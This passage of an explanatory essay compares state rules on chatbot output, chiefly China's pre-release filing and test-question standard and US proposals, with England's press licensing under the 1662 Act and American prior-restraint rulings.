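# Government Rules on What Language Models May Say, Compared with the Licensing of the Press

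## Licensing, prior restraint and where a chatbot's answers come from

Several governments now regulate what chatbots tell their users. China requires companies to get approval before offering a chatbot to the public. In the United States, the federal government sets conditions on the models it buys. In July 2026 the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which polices misleading business conduct, proposed treating some slanted answers as consumer deception. The closest historical precedent is press licensing, a legal requirement to get official permission before printing a text or working as a printer. England licensed its press, with interruptions, until 1695.

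The printer Samuel Simmons bought John Milton's *Paradise Lost* for £5 in April 1667. He needed a licence to print it lawfully, because Parliament had renewed licensing in 1662. Thomas Tomkyns, a chaplain to the archbishop of Canterbury, signed the licence on the inside cover of the manuscript, where it can still be seen. The Morgan Library & Museum's *Folio 1v* transcribes it, starting with the Latin word *imprimatur*, "let it be printed". Printers usually threw a manuscript away once they had set the type. In *John Milton's Paradise Lost*, the museum's curators suggest that the licence may explain why the manuscript of Book I survives when those of the other nine books do not.

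Apple needed a comparable permission for Apple Intelligence, the set of AI features on its devices, which in China will run on Alibaba's Qwen model. On July 15, 2026, China's internet regulator, the Cyberspace Administration of China, published a list that cleared seven AI services for phones, including Apple's and Samsung's, according to Caixin's *China Clears Mobile AI Models, Paving Way for Apple Intelligence* (2026). Any company that offers generative AI to the Chinese public must appear on such a list, as Tolomia (2026) explains in *Apple Intelligence wins China approval, with Alibaba's AI model powering the rollout*. In March 2026, the features had appeared by mistake on iPhones in China, without approval, and then disappeared. A Shanghai lawyer quoted in The Next Web's *Apple Intelligence briefly goes live in China without approval* thought the mistake had exposed Apple to administrative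 penalties.

Simmons and Apple both had to wait for an official's approval. Tomkyns could read the text he was approving, but the Chinese regulator was approving a system that had not yet written its answers to users.

### Restraint before publication and punishment after it

Licensing is one kind of prior restraint, a control that stops speech before publication. The alternative is a penalty after publication, when a court may punish the author or publisher, or award damages to someone the text harmed. Readers never see what a prior restraint stops, so they cannot judge whether the official was right to stop it.

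A content mandate is a government rule on what a language model (the text-generating system inside a chatbot) must or must not say. Compelled speech is anything the state forces a person or company to say. If a government orders a company to make its chatbot describe a disputed border in approved words, that is a content mandate, and it is also compelled speech if the law treats the chatbot's words as the company's own. If a company must write a warning label and attach it to its chatbot, the label is compelled speech even if the chatbot's answers stay the same.

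William Blackstone, the English jurist whose *Commentaries* appeared between 1765 and 1769, defined press freedom solely as "laying no previous restraints upon publications". Anyone who then published something illegal "must take the consequence of his own temerity". In the longer passage reprinted in The Volokh Conspiracy's *Blackstone's Commentaries (1765-69) on Seditious Libel*, he lists fines and corporal punishment at the court's discretion, and maintains that such punishment does not infringe the liberty of the press "properly understood". Illegal matter included most criticism of government, according to Bird's *Liberties of Press and Speech* (2016). An English pamphleteer could therefore attack a minister without anyone's permission and then be punished for it.

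American courts inherited Blackstone's rule and had to decide what else counts as a previous restraint. A 1925 Minnesota law let judges shut down a "malicious, scandalous and defamatory" newspaper as a public nuisance. *The Saturday Press*, a Minneapolis paper, had accused the chief of police of graft and of illicit relations with gangsters. After nine issues, the county attorney won an order barring its publishers from putting out the paper or any other like it. Violating the order could bring a fine of up to $1,000 or a year in jail. The state never alleged that the articles were false. To escape the order, a publisher had to show both that his charges were true and that he had printed them "with good motives and for justifiable ends".

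In *Near v. Minnesota* (1931), no licenser was involved, but a court order stopped a newspaper's tenth issue after nine had reached readers. Chief Justice Charles Evans Hughes called this "the essence of censorship", and the U.S. Supreme Court struck down the law behind the order. Hughes rejected the argument that the law was acceptable because a publisher could defend himself by proving the truth. If a legislature may demand that proof before a court, he reasoned, it may also demand it before an administrative officer and go on to decide which ends are justifiable. That would be "but a step to a complete system of censorship". So a truth test does not make a prior restraint acceptable, which matters for any scheme that would check a chatbot's accuracy before release.

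Hughes allowed exceptions, such as the sailing dates of troopships in wartime, obscenity and incitement to violence. He also addressed the main criticism of Blackstone, the jurist Thomas Cooley's objection that press freedom would be "a mockery and a delusion" if officials could punish harmless publications afterwards. Hughes agreed that the constitutional guarantee went further than Blackstone's, but he left open how much punishment after publication it permits.

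In 1956 Rhode Island created a Commission to Encourage Morality in Youth, which could not ban books or prosecute anyone but wrote letters to distributors. Max Silverstein & Sons, a paperback wholesaler, had received at least 35 by the time of the lawsuit. In them the commission named books that a majority of its members found objectionable for readers under 18, thanked Silverstein in advance for his "cooperation", and usually reminded him of its duty to recommend prosecutions. The police had copies of the lists, and an officer would usually visit to ask what he had done. Silverstein refused orders for the books, collected unsold copies from shops and returned them to the publishers. The listed books included *Peyton Place*, and the state's attorney general conceded that several of them were not legally obscene.

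The state argued that it had only given legal advice. In *Bantam Books, Inc. v. Sullivan* (1963), the U.S. Supreme Court called the letters "thinly veiled threats" and treated the scheme as a prior restraint. The Court thought it more dangerous than the usual licensing system. No publisher got a hearing before his book went on the list, no judge reviewed the choice, and nobody explained what "objectionable" meant. A wholesaler has little reason to go to court over a few titles. Four publishers brought the case because they had more to lose.

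The current term for this method is official pressure: threats, letters or public demands by officials that push a company to change its output without a binding order. The ruling does not forbid every private word between an official and a company. Law enforcement officers may still consult a distributor if they really mean to help him obey a valid law. Justice John Marshall Harlan, dissenting, thought the commission needed only to mend its tone. Its opinions bound nobody, he pointed out, and a publisher with competent lawyers could ask a court to settle the matter or simply wait for a prosecution. His argument is stronger for a large company than for a wholesaler with a policeman at the door, and most providers of well-known chatbots are large companies. (A provider is the company that offers a language model or chatbot to users.)

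Maryland had a plain licensing system, for films. An exhibitor had to submit each film to a board of censors before showing it. Ronald Freedman showed *Revenge at Daybreak* at his Baltimore theatre without submitting it. The state agreed that the film broke none of its standards and would have received a licence, and convicted him anyway. The U.S. Supreme Court's *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965) reversed the conviction. The justices did not forbid film licensing as such. They held that a censor may require advance submission only under three conditions:

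1. The censor must prove that the law does not protect the film. The exhibitor does not have to prove that it does.
2. Within a short, fixed period the censor must either grant the licence or go to court. Any ban in the meantime may only preserve the existing state of affairs, and only briefly.
3. The courts must reach a final decision promptly.

Justice William Brennan reasoned that a censor, whose "business is to censor", will tend to be less careful of free expression than a judge. Maryland's record supported this, since the state's highest court had overturned the board in every reported case. But the only appeal whose length had been reported took four months to reach a first ruling and six to reach a final one, and few exhibitors will fight that long over one film. The result is a chilling effect, in which people withhold lawful speech because they fear a penalty or cannot tell what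 is allowed. In 1968 the U.S. Supreme Court applied the same test to a film ordinance in Illinois and found that 50 to 57 days was too long for a censor to take before going to court.

These rulings bind only American governments, but they suggest questions to ask about any approval system: who has to prove the case, how long the official may take, and whether a judge can overrule the official. They were also written for finished works, such as the film *Revenge at Daybreak*, which a judge can watch. No judge can read everything a chatbot will say next year, so a rule on chatbots has to regulate the process that produces the answers.

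### How a model comes to give an answer

That process has four steps, and a government can intervene at any of them.

A chatbot's answers start with its training text. Developers gather an enormous body of writing and train a model to predict it. The model assigns a probability to each possible next word, given the words so far, and training raises the probability of the word that actually came next. Suppose seven in ten passages about a disputed massacre blame one army and three in ten blame the other. A model that matched this text perfectly would blame the first army about seven times in ten. Its predictions of the text would be accurate, whichever army was guilty. People choose the training text, and a government can intervene by forbidding some sources or requiring others.

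In the next stage, post-training, developers shape how a model answers. After the first stage, a model can continue text, but it often fails to stop at the right point and has no consistent way of replying to questions. A common remedy is reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people compare several answers to the same question and mark the one they prefer, and developers adjust the model to give more answers of that kind. The resulting model reflects the preferences of the raters and of whoever wrote their guidelines. Developers also teach a model most of its refusals during post-training. A rule that a chatbot must decline certain political questions, or answer them in a set way, can take effect at this stage.

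The third step is the provider's standing instructions, usually called the system prompt, which the model receives as ordinary text before the user's first message. The prompt might tell the model to be brief, to avoid medical advice, or to present both sides of a controversy. A provider can rewrite it in minutes without retraining the model, which makes it an easy target for an official who wants a quick change. It is also easy to disclose, since the text already exists. Reading it will not always show how the model behaves, because the model may follow instructions unevenly.

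The last stage is filtering, in which separate programs check the user's message on its way in and the model's answer on its way out. The crudest filters use a list of banned words. Others score how likely each message is to fall into a banned category, and the provider chooses the score at which to block it. A stricter setting blocks more banned messages but also more harmless ones. A government can supply the list or the categories. Filters don't change the model, so they can block answers it would otherwise give.

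Different companies may handle different steps. In Apple's case, Alibaba built the model and Apple offers the service, so the approval Apple needs also depends on Alibaba's work. Users can handle some steps themselves with open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download, run and modify. A user who runs one on his own computer can write new instructions, leave out the filters and even redo some of the post-training, and a rule addressed to the original provider will not apply to him.

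Language models have no untouched, neutral version for developers to distort, though officials who want a "neutral" model sometimes assume they do. The model that comes out of the first stage of training reflects somebody's selection of text and is not much use to anyone, and every way of making it useful involves a judgment about which answers are better. A developer ordered to remove all human influence would therefore have no neutral version to restore. Public Knowledge, Fight for the Future and the Electronic Frontier Foundation reject the officials' assumption in their *Comments* (2026) on the FTC's proposal. The three groups campaign for free expression and digital rights and want the FTC to withdraw the proposal, so they are not neutral either, but they are right about the engineering.

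This argument has limits. The three groups accept that individual statements in an answer can be accurate or inaccurate, so a regulator could still object to a particular falsehood. Teaching a model to stop at the end of an answer and teaching it to deny a documented famine are both choices, but nobody needs a neutral baseline to tell them apart. The harder cases lie between these and involve emphasis, framing and which facts a short answer leaves out. In those cases, a rule that demands "accuracy" lets whoever enforces it decide.

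Human choices can also affect a model's answers only indirectly. In *The AI Attenuation Problem*, Newman discusses a question Justice Amy Coney Barrett raised in a 2024 social media case: if a company tells an AI tool to remove "hateful" posts and leaves it to determine which posts are hateful, has any person made an expressive choice? American courts have not settled how far the Constitution protects a model's output as speech.

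### The controls now in use

Governments also make rules about dangerous capabilities, such as a model's ability to help someone build a weapon or break into a computer network. The controls that follow concern what a model asserts, for instance about politics, history or public figures:

- Approval before release. The main example is filing, the Chinese procedure by which a provider submits a chatbot for assessment and registration before public release.
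- Purchasing conditions. A government buys only models that meet its terms, as under the US executive order of July 2025 titled "Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government".
- Official pressure, the method of the Rhode Island commission, now aimed at AI companies.
- Deception law. The FTC's proposal rests on its deception authority, the power under Section 5 of the FTC Act to act against misleading business conduct.
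- Disclosure duties, which make a provider publish facts about its model, such as its system prompt or the sources of its training text.
- Liability, which lets a person whom a false answer has harmed claim damages from the provider.

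## How England licensed its printers until 1695

England developed its system of approval before printing over more than a century, and the book trade did much of this work. In 1557 Queen Mary I gave a charter to the Stationers' Company, the London guild of printers, bookbinders and booksellers. After that, only its members and people with a royal patent could lawfully print for sale. In the charter's preamble, the Crown complained of "seditious and heretical books", and historians have often read the charter as a bargain in which the stationers agreed to police the press for the Crown in return for a monopoly.

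Deazley (2008), in *Commentary on the Stationers' Royal Charter 1557*, doubts that the bargain was so clear. The guild had asked for a charter as early as 1542. Mary's Protestant half-sister Elizabeth confirmed the charter in 1559 in almost the same words, including its commitment to Catholic doctrine, so she can hardly have valued it as a tool of religious censorship. Members got exclusive rights from the charter. A member who wanted to print a book asked the Company's wardens for permission and entered the title in its register, and after that no other member could print it. The wardens' permission settled who owned a book and did not mean that the government approved of its contents.

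In 1559 Elizabeth introduced a separate requirement for official approval, but most printers ignored it. The bibliographer W. W. Greg counted about fifty official licences among the 1,600 titles that stationers entered in the register between 1557 and 1571. Stationers seem to have thought that only religious, political and foreign books needed a licence. For most of the books it feared, Elizabeth's government acted after publication, using proclamations and treason statutes. A statute of 1581 set the death penalty for printing seditious slander against her.

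### The Star Chamber decrees and the collapse of 1641

The Star Chamber, a court of royal councillors and judges that sat without a jury, tightened the rules in 1586. *Commentary on Star Chamber Decree 1586* (Deazley, 2008) describes how hard the Stationers' Company lobbied for the change. Poorer printers were pirating the profitable titles that royal patents reserved for a few stationers. The Company's leaders warned the Privy Council that heresy and treason would spread "if every man maie print", and the decree came seven weeks later. Printers had to register every press with the Company and could keep none outside London, Oxford and Cambridge. The archbishop of Canterbury and the bishop of London had to see every work before anyone printed it. The Company's wardens could have an illegal press "sawed in peeces" or battered at a smith's forge, and return what was left to its owner.

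In 1637 the Star Chamber went further with a decree that divided licensing by subject among judges, Secretaries of State and churchmen, and required a new licence for every reprint (full text in Rushworth, *The Star Chamber on printing, 1637*). Each printer had to give a bond of £300 that he would print only licensed books. Anyone else who set up a press faced the pillory and a whipping through the City of London. Robertson (2009), in *Censorship and Conflict in Seventeenth-Century England*, considers licensing in the 1630s the strictest of any decade that century.

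The 1637 decree lasted four years. In July 1641 Parliament, then in open conflict with Charles I, abolished the Star Chamber and the High Commission, the church court that shared in enforcement. Junior printers then opened their own shops, and stationers pirated each other's books. By April 1643 the Company was petitioning Parliament for new controls. The Company argued that stationers could prosecute illegal printers more effectively than anyone else, and in the same document it asked for secure ownership of titles (Deazley 2008, *Commentary on the Humble Remonstrance of the Company of Stationers 1643*).

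Parliament also had reason to agree, because its earlier orders against unlicensed pamphlets had failed. In the preamble to its Order of June 1643 (British History Online, *An Ordinance for the Regulating of Printing*, 1911), it admitted that they had "taken little or no effect". So many people had set up private presses "in corners" that it was impossible to find them all. Some stationers had also pirated the best-selling books of colleagues who informed against them, in revenge.

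The Licensing Order of 1643 moved the power to license from the Crown's officials to people whom Parliament chose. British History Online's *A Particular of the Names of the Licensers* (1911) lists twelve for divinity alone. Searchers could break open doors and locks and arrest authors as well as printers. Prisoners had to pay their captors for their trouble before they could be released. John Milton wrote *Areopagitica* (1644) against the Order, but Parliament continued licensing.

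### One manuscript under the Act of 1662

After the monarchy returned in 1660, Parliament's wartime orders had no legal force, because no king had agreed to them. Charles II pressed for a new law. His Secretary of State told the Commons that too much liberty of the press had been a great cause of the rebellion. In May 1662 Parliament passed the Licensing Act, most of which it copied from the decree of 1637.

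*Paradise Lost* shows how the Act worked on a single manuscript. Samuel Simmons first needed the right licenser, and the statute, printed in full in British History Online's *An Act for preventing the frequent Abuses in printing*, assigned one to each kind of book:

| Kind of book | Who could license it |
|---|---|
| Common law | The Lord Chancellor or Lord Keeper, or one of the senior judges |
| English history and affairs of state | A Secretary of State |
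| Heraldry and titles of honour | The Earl Marshal, or the heralds if there was none |
| Everything else, including religion, medicine and philosophy | The archbishop of Canterbury or the bishop of London |
| Books for printing at Oxford or Cambridge, except law and state affairs | The university's chancellor or vice-chancellor |

The officials in the first four rows could appoint deputies. An epic poem fell under "everything else", so the archbishop's chaplain, Thomas Tomkyns, read it.

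For a book in English, the licenser could demand two handwritten copies. He kept one, so that nobody could change the text after he had approved it. He returned the other to the printer after certifying on it that the book held nothing against the Christian faith, the Church of England or the government, and nothing "contrary to good life or good manners". If the licenser had taken only one copy, the printer had to return it to him after printing. The licence covered the title, preface, dedication and index as well as the text, and a printer who later added a new preface needed approval for it. The Act set no deadline for the licenser's decision and gave the author no appeal.

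Simmons also had to enter the book in the Stationers' register, which secured his ownership. He had to print the licence at the front, with the licenser's name, and put his own name on the book. He had to include the author's name only if the licenser asked for it. Before selling the book, he had to deliver three copies on the best paper to the Company, for the king's library and the two universities.

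Licensers saw only the manuscripts that people brought to them, so the Act also controlled equipment. Anyone who set up a press or knowingly let a room for one had to tell the Company first, as did carpenters who built presses, smiths who forged their ironwork and founders who cast type. The fine for failing to do so was £5, half of which went to whoever brought the case. The Act limited the trade to twenty master printers, apart from the king's and the universities', and each had to give a £300 bond like that of 1637. Parliament blamed much of the "secret Printing in corners" on unemployed journeymen (trained printers who worked for wages), so it required any master without a journeyman to hire one who asked for work, whether or not he needed him.

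Royal messengers with a warrant from the king or a Secretary of State could search for unlicensed books, as could the master and wardens of the Stationers' Company. Both had to bring a constable. They could enter any printer's or bookseller's premises whenever they thought fit, but they needed a special warrant to search the houses of peers or of people outside the book trade. They could demand to see the licence for whatever was on the press, seize unlicensed sheets and arrest the people responsible. A justice of the peace then had to jail the prisoners until trial.

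If Simmons had printed the poem without Tomkyns's signature, a first conviction would have barred him from printing for three years, and a second would have barred him for life. The judges could also have imposed a fine, prison or corporal punishment "not extending to Life or Limb". He would also have risked losing his £300 bond over a manuscript he had bought for £5.

A clause near the end of the Act let one printer, the stationer John Streater, carry on printing "as if this Act had never beene made".

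### L'Estrange and the secret presses

In a 1663 tract, the royalist pamphleteer Roger L'Estrange argued that the Act relied on the wrong people. The stationers sold the books they were supposed to find, he said, so the law expected them "to Prosecute their own Agents, and to Punish Themselves". That August the king made him Surveyor of the Press, the official in charge of finding illegal printing. The appointment also let him license the few kinds of work that the Act's categories did not cover.

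In return for his services, L'Estrange got the sole right to publish short newspapers (Deazley 2008, *Commentary on the Licensing Act 1662*). He therefore profited when his searches turned up illegal news. He did much of the detective work himself until 1666. From 1667 messengers who answered directly to the Secretary of State took over, and one of them, Robert Stephens, was still searching printers' premises in the later years of the century. Some messengers carried general warrants, which did not name a particular suspect.

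Printers of illegal books had reason to ignore the rule about putting a name on them, and the evidence about where such books came from is still confusing. The standard catalogue of the period's books lists James Dymock's *The Great Sacrifice of the New Law* (1676), a translation of the Roman Mass, as printed in Antwerp, but government papers from the same year describe it as printed in London. In *‘Very Knaves Besides’*, a study of the illegal Catholic book trade, Reutcke (2020) suggests that there may have been two editions, some of the printing may have been done abroad, or the catalogue may be wrong.

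The Act protected the doctrine of the Church of England, so Catholic books were an obvious target, and officials did pursue some of them. In 1666 a printer named Milburn faced a charge over the Earl of Castlemaine's defence of English Catholics. Reutcke nevertheless questions whether anyone wanted full enforcement. She finds that the Company, L'Estrange and Henry Compton, the bishop of London, each used the Act for their own purposes and at times informally tolerated the people who made and sold Catholic books. In her view Parliament kept renewing the Act because it was so flexible. Her evidence comes from one religious minority in London, so it may not describe how officials treated others, such as republican pamphleteers. Still, her findings suggest that a surviving illegal book is weak evidence that the searchers failed to find its printer, because they may have known him and left him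 alone.

### How much escaped the licensers

Historians cannot directly count the books printed without a licence under the 1662 Act. The Stationers' register was supposed to record the licenser of each book, but many stationers got a licence and then skipped registration to save the fourpenny fee. Books from Oxford, Cambridge and York did not need an entry, and in the early 1690s somebody apparently tore pages out of the register to make piracy easier. Only a fraction of licensed works carried the printed licence that the Act required, so a book with no entry and no printed licence may still have had a licenser's signature on the manuscript.

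Earlier figures suggest how far practice differed from the law. Greg estimated that stationers entered 60 to 70 percent of London's books in the register between 1576 and 1640, and many entries showed no official approval. In 1585, the year before the Star Chamber's decree, only 13 percent of entries showed approval.

Historians have counted the works that came under official suspicion in the later period. D. F. McKenzie searched the journals of Parliament, the State Papers and the Company's court books for 1641 to 1700 and found about 400 suspect works. That was 0.4 percent of an estimated output of 100,000, and he concluded that fear of the courts had almost no effect on the trade. Robertson searched more widely, including in trial records, county court files and L'Estrange's own writings. He found at least 2,500 suspect titles and editions, against about 90,600 that survive from the period,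 or roughly 2.75 percent. Both men left out newspapers, which the government suppressed with some success.

Robertson's total is better because he used many more records and counted editions the same way on both sides of the comparison. But it covers only works that officials noticed, so it leaves out unlicensed almanacs that offended nobody and seditious pamphlets that nobody caught. It will also miss some books that the censors stopped completely. Charles II blocked *Behemoth*, Thomas Hobbes's history of the civil war, and for decades the official records contained no trace of the decision. A low percentage could therefore mean that censorship was light or that authors had learned what not to write.

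### Why the Commons let the Act lapse

Parliament had passed the Act for only two years. It renewed the Act in 1664 and 1665, then let it lapse in 1679, during the struggle over whether the king's Catholic brother James could inherit the throne. L'Estrange's powers lapsed with it. Charles II banned unlicensed newspapers by proclamation in 1680. Parliament revived the Act after James became king in 1685, and renewed it once more in 1693.

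In January 1695 a Commons committee included the Licensing Act in a list of expiring laws that it recommended renewing again. The House struck the Act off the list in February without a formal vote. The Lords put it back, and the Commons drew up reasons for refusing, which Edward Clarke, the MP for Taunton, presented on April 17. The Lords gave way the next day. The Act expired on May 3, according to Treadwell's *The stationers and the printing acts*.

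British History Online's *House of Commons Journal Volume 11* preserves all eighteen reasons, about twelve of which concern the book trade. The Company had a monopoly on most of the classical authors, so scholars had to pay high prices for bad editions. Imported books could enter only through London, where they might rot at the customs house while the importer waited for a bishop to send somebody to inspect them. A customs officer could not open a packet of books until the inspectors arrived, though he had to open it to know that it held books. A smith could be fined £5 for ironwork whose purpose he might not know. The last reason was that the Commons saw "no Cause to distinguish" Streater from the king's other subjects.

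The remaining objections come closer to the liberty of the press. The Act fixed no fee for a licence, and the Commons said that licensers had used this to oppress people. Messengers could search anyone's house by day or night, and judges could punish almost as they pleased. In their fifteenth reason, the Commons objected to the ban on "offensive" books because nobody had defined the word. If James II had kept his throne, they argued, officials would have applied it to books against Catholicism. (The *Journal* prints a stray "not" that reverses the meaning.) This objection concerns power as well as drafting, since a vague standard lets the current government decide which books it covers. But the Commons did not say that a well-drafted licensing law would be wrong.

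The first reason is not fully convincing. The Commons complained that the Act "in no-wise answered the End for which it was made", because it set no penalty for printing sedition and left that to the ordinary courts. But printing seditious books breached the Act, and the clause barring offenders from the trade applied to every breach. Perhaps the Commons meant that the Act set no special penalty for sedition. Even so, the ordinary courts could punish a seditious author with or without licensing, which made the Act easier to give up.

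Several of these complaints came from the philosopher John Locke, whose cousin had married Clarke. Locke urged Clarke in 1693 to think of book buyers as well as booksellers, and in 1694 he wrote a long memorandum against the Act. He was harshest about the "lazy, ignorant Company of Stationers" and its badly printed classics. He suggested that a publisher's ownership of a book should end 50 or 70 years after its first printing or its author's death. He also argued on principle that people should be as free to print as to speak, and should answer to the law afterwards if they broke it. He compared licensing to gagging a man in case he talked heresy or sedition.

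The Commons left that argument out. Deazley concludes that their reasons had little to do with freedom of speech, and quotes the historian J. P. Kenyon, who thought the stationers' power persuaded them more than "any abstract love of freedom". The two Houses were also quarrelling over procedure. Clarke told Locke that the Commons would reject the Lords' amendment partly because the Lords had no right to start a bill that imposed money penalties. The list may not show what MPs believed, because Clarke's committee wrote it to persuade the House of Lords, where the bishops sat. An argument about rotting books was more likely to win over the Lords than an attack on the bishops' right to judge what people read.

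### Libel trials and the stamp tax

When licensing ended, the other laws against dangerous printing stayed in force. The government tried several times in the following years to bring licensing back, but failed. It came to rely mainly on seditious libel, the crime of publishing words that brought the government into disrepute. Proving that the words were true was no defence. In 1704 Lord Chief Justice Holt reasoned that no government could survive if nobody were held responsible for giving people "an ill opinion of the government". Until Parliament changed the rule in 1792, juries decided little more than whether the defendant had published the words, and the judge decided whether they were criminal. Printers no longer needed a chaplain's approval before publishing, but they had to guess whether a judge would later find the text criminal.

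In 1712 Parliament passed the Stamp Act, which charged a halfpenny on each copy of a newspaper of half a sheet or less, a penny on one of up to a full sheet, and a shilling on every advertisement. The tax raised money and made cheap political papers harder to sell. *The Spectator*, the daily paper of Joseph Addison and Richard Steele, doubled its price to twopence. Other publishers avoided the tax on each copy by printing their newspapers on a sheet and a half, because anything longer than one sheet counted as a pamphlet and was charged a small duty per edition. Parliament closed this loophole in 1725.

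## How China approves chatbots before release

A company that offers a chatbot in China needs approval before release, whereas an English printer after 1695 did not. The company also remains responsible for what the chatbot writes after release. These duties come from the Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services, which the Cyberspace Administration of China and six other government bodies issued on July 10, 2023. The measures took effect that August.

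### Who needs approval

The *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2023), available in unofficial translation from the online archive AGORA, cover anyone who uses generative AI to offer text, images, audio or video to the public in mainland China, including through an interface that other companies' software can call. Article 2 exempts companies, universities and research institutes that develop or use the technology without offering it to the public. The Measures therefore don't apply to a bank that gives its own staff a chatbot, or to a laboratory that trains a model and experiments on it. If a service based abroad breaks the rules, Article 20 lets the regulator call in other agencies to take "technical measures" against it, which presumably means blocking it.

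Under Article 17, a service needs approval only if it has "public opinion properties or the capacity for social mobilization", a phrase the Measures do not define. *SB 1047 with Socialist Characteristics*, an article by the pseudonymous writer Bit Wise in the newsletter ChinaTalk, reports that in practice the requirement covers every chatbot open to the public, and that officials may also apply it to some products that companies sell only to other businesses. The article draws on interviews from spring 2024 with Chinese lawyers who had taken companies through the process.

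### What Article 4 demands and forbids

Article 4 begins with an instruction to "Uphold the Core Socialist Values", twelve values, including patriotism, harmony and the rule of law, that the Communist Party has promoted since 2012. It then forbids content that incites people to overturn the socialist system, endangers national security, harms "the nation's image", encourages separatism or undermines social stability. It also forbids the promotion of terrorism, ethnic hatred, violence and obscenity, and "fake and harmful information".

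The rest of Article 4 would be less controversial elsewhere. Providers must take steps against discrimination, respect intellectual property and trade secrets, avoid harming people's health, reputation or privacy, and make answers more accurate and reliable.

The duty of accuracy can conflict with the political bans. An accurate account of a police shooting might well harm the nation's image, and Article 4 makes no exception for true statements. The Measures also don't explain what harms the nation's image. Article 22 defines three terms, none of them from Article 4's list of forbidden content. In 1695 the House of Commons likewise complained that the Licensing Act did not define "offensive".

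### Filing, step by step

The Chinese word for filing suggests that a company merely notifies the government. For older systems, such as the algorithms that recommend videos, that was roughly true, since a company had ten working days after launch to submit its details. Chatbot companies usually still complete this older filing, which Bit Wise's sources considered largely a formality. They then go through a second and much harder one, which a guide for local companies, the Guangzhou government's *广州市算法备案、大模型备案及登记指引*, sets out in six steps:

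1. The company contacts the provincial office of the internet regulator and gets a filing form.
2. It gathers its documents. They include a safety assessment report, the user agreement, the privacy policy, the rules for the people who label its training data, the list of keywords it blocks, and its test questions.
3. It tests the model itself, writes up the results and sets up accounts for the officials.
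4. The provincial office reads the documents and tests the model. If it is not satisfied, the company changes the documents or the model as the office advises and submits them again.
5. The provincial office sends the application to the national regulator, which reviews the documents and the technology a second time.
6. The national regulator issues a filing number and publishes it, or the company has to file again.

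The company must provide two kinds of test account, one with its extra moderation rules switched on and one with them switched off. An official can ask both the same question to see whether an acceptable answer comes from the model's training or from a filter that blocked a bad one.

A company that builds its service directly on somebody else's filed model can use a shorter procedure called registration. The provincial office handles it and does not ask for a safety assessment report. According to the Cyberspace Administration of China's *关于发布生成式人工智能服务已备案信息的公告（2026年9月至10月）* (2026), 1,245 services had completed the full filing by October 31, 2026.

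Bit Wise quotes two scholars who disagree about whether filing is a licence. Angela Huyue Zhang cites lawyers who have observed that many companies now only have to register their safety assessments with local offices. Matt Sheehan found that regulators withheld acceptance until they were satisfied with the model, which made the process "more like a licensing regime". The Guangzhou guide supports Sheehan, because a company gets its number only after two sets of officials have reviewed the model. Zhang's description may fit registration better than filing.

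One lawyer told Bit Wise that a company cannot really fail, since it can always adjust the model and try again. But some companies may have to keep trying for a long time, and outsiders cannot tell how many gave up because the government publishes only the successful filings. The company has to satisfy the officials, and the Guangzhou guide sets no deadline for them and mentions no appeal to a court. An American film censor working under these rules would fail all three conditions in *Freedman v. Maryland*. India's government also told companies in 2024 to get permission before releasing untested models, but it soon dropped the demand.

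### The numbers in the national standard

Article 4 is not precise enough to test against, so officials and companies used a technical document from February 2024 until a national standard, GB/T 45654-2025, took effect on November 1, 2025. Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) has translated the standard as *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2025). Alibaba Cloud, Baidu, Huawei Cloud and DeepSeek helped draft it, alongside universities and a research institute of the Ministry of Public Security.

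The standard lists 31 risks. Eight are violations of socialist core values and largely repeat the bans in Article 4. Nine concern discrimination, five concern commercial wrongs such as copyright infringement, and seven concern harm to other people's rights. The last two, serious inaccuracy and unhelpfulness, apply to services such as medical or financial advice.

The provider draws up its own list of keywords and three banks of test questions, then tests random samples of the questions on its model:

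| What the provider prepares | Minimum size | Sample tested | Pass mark |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keywords to block | 10,000 | None | None |
| Questions on all 31 risks | 2,000 | 1,000 checked by people, 1,000 by software | At least 90% of answers free of every risk, in both checks |
| Questions the model should refuse | 500 | 300 | At least 95% refused |
| Questions the model should answer | 500 | 300 | At most 5% refused |

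The provider has to update the keywords every week and the questions every month. At least 200 keywords must relate to each of the eight risks in the first group, and at least 100 to each kind of discrimination. The other three groups have no minimum number of keywords. Political content also gets more test questions than topics such as privacy.

The drafters kept these figures from the 2024 document but changed their status. Only the 90% pass mark is in the main text of the new standard, and the other figures in the table are in an appendix marked "for reference". Chinese law treats this kind of standard as recommended, but the figures are not optional in practice. According to *China's GenAI Content Security Standard*, a Bit Wise explainer based on a 2024 draft, the technology company NetEase reported that provincial offices often ask for higher scores. NetEase advised companies to prepare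 5,000 to 10,000 test questions and to show a refusal rate of at least 97%. It sells compliance services, so it has a reason to make the regulators sound strict, but companies are still unlikely to risk submitting only the minimum.

### Refusing some questions and answering others

To pass the two refusal tests, a model can answer at most 15 of 300 forbidden questions and refuse at most 15 of 300 permitted ones. A model that refused everything would pass the first test but fail the second.

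The limit on refusals protects users from a chatbot that avoids every difficult subject, but it also prevents a provider from keeping its model silent about politics. The permitted questions must include at least 20 on each of several subjects, among them China's political system, its history, its image and its "heroic martyrs", people the state honours for dying in its service. China's 2019 rules on online content classify "distorting, vilifying, desecrating or denying" the martyrs' deeds as illegal, according to Conventus Law's *The Basic Requirements for the Security of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services*. Refusing to discuss a revolutionary hero therefore counts against a chatbot in one test, and debunking him counts against it in another. The safest course for the provider is to train the model to repeat the official account, so in such cases the rule goes beyond censorship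 and comes close to compelled speech.

Providers can get around this by writing easy questions, because the standard doesn't set a level of difficulty. Twenty questions about famous dates would satisfy the minimum for history. The officials who receive the list can object to it, and they can put their own questions to the model. A company with a specialised chatbot can also leave irrelevant subjects out of the permitted questions, but it must then add them to the forbidden ones. For example, a medical chatbot that is not meant to discuss history has to refuse to discuss it.

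The standard also requires providers to make answers more accurate, meaning closer to "common scientific knowledge and mainstream perception". Mainstream perception can be wrong, and officials have considerable influence over it in a country where the state controls the news. The standard does not specify what a model should do when mainstream perception conflicts with scientific knowledge.

The provider must also write down how its staff will recognise each of the 31 risks in an answer, which means defining the risks in practice. Conventus Law, commenting on an earlier draft, thought the boundaries of illegal and undesirable content were hard to draw, which might make some companies too cautious and others too relaxed. In England the licenser decided what was contrary to "good manners", whereas a Chinese company must first guess the official meaning and then learn from the provincial office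 whether it guessed correctly.

### Controls on the training text

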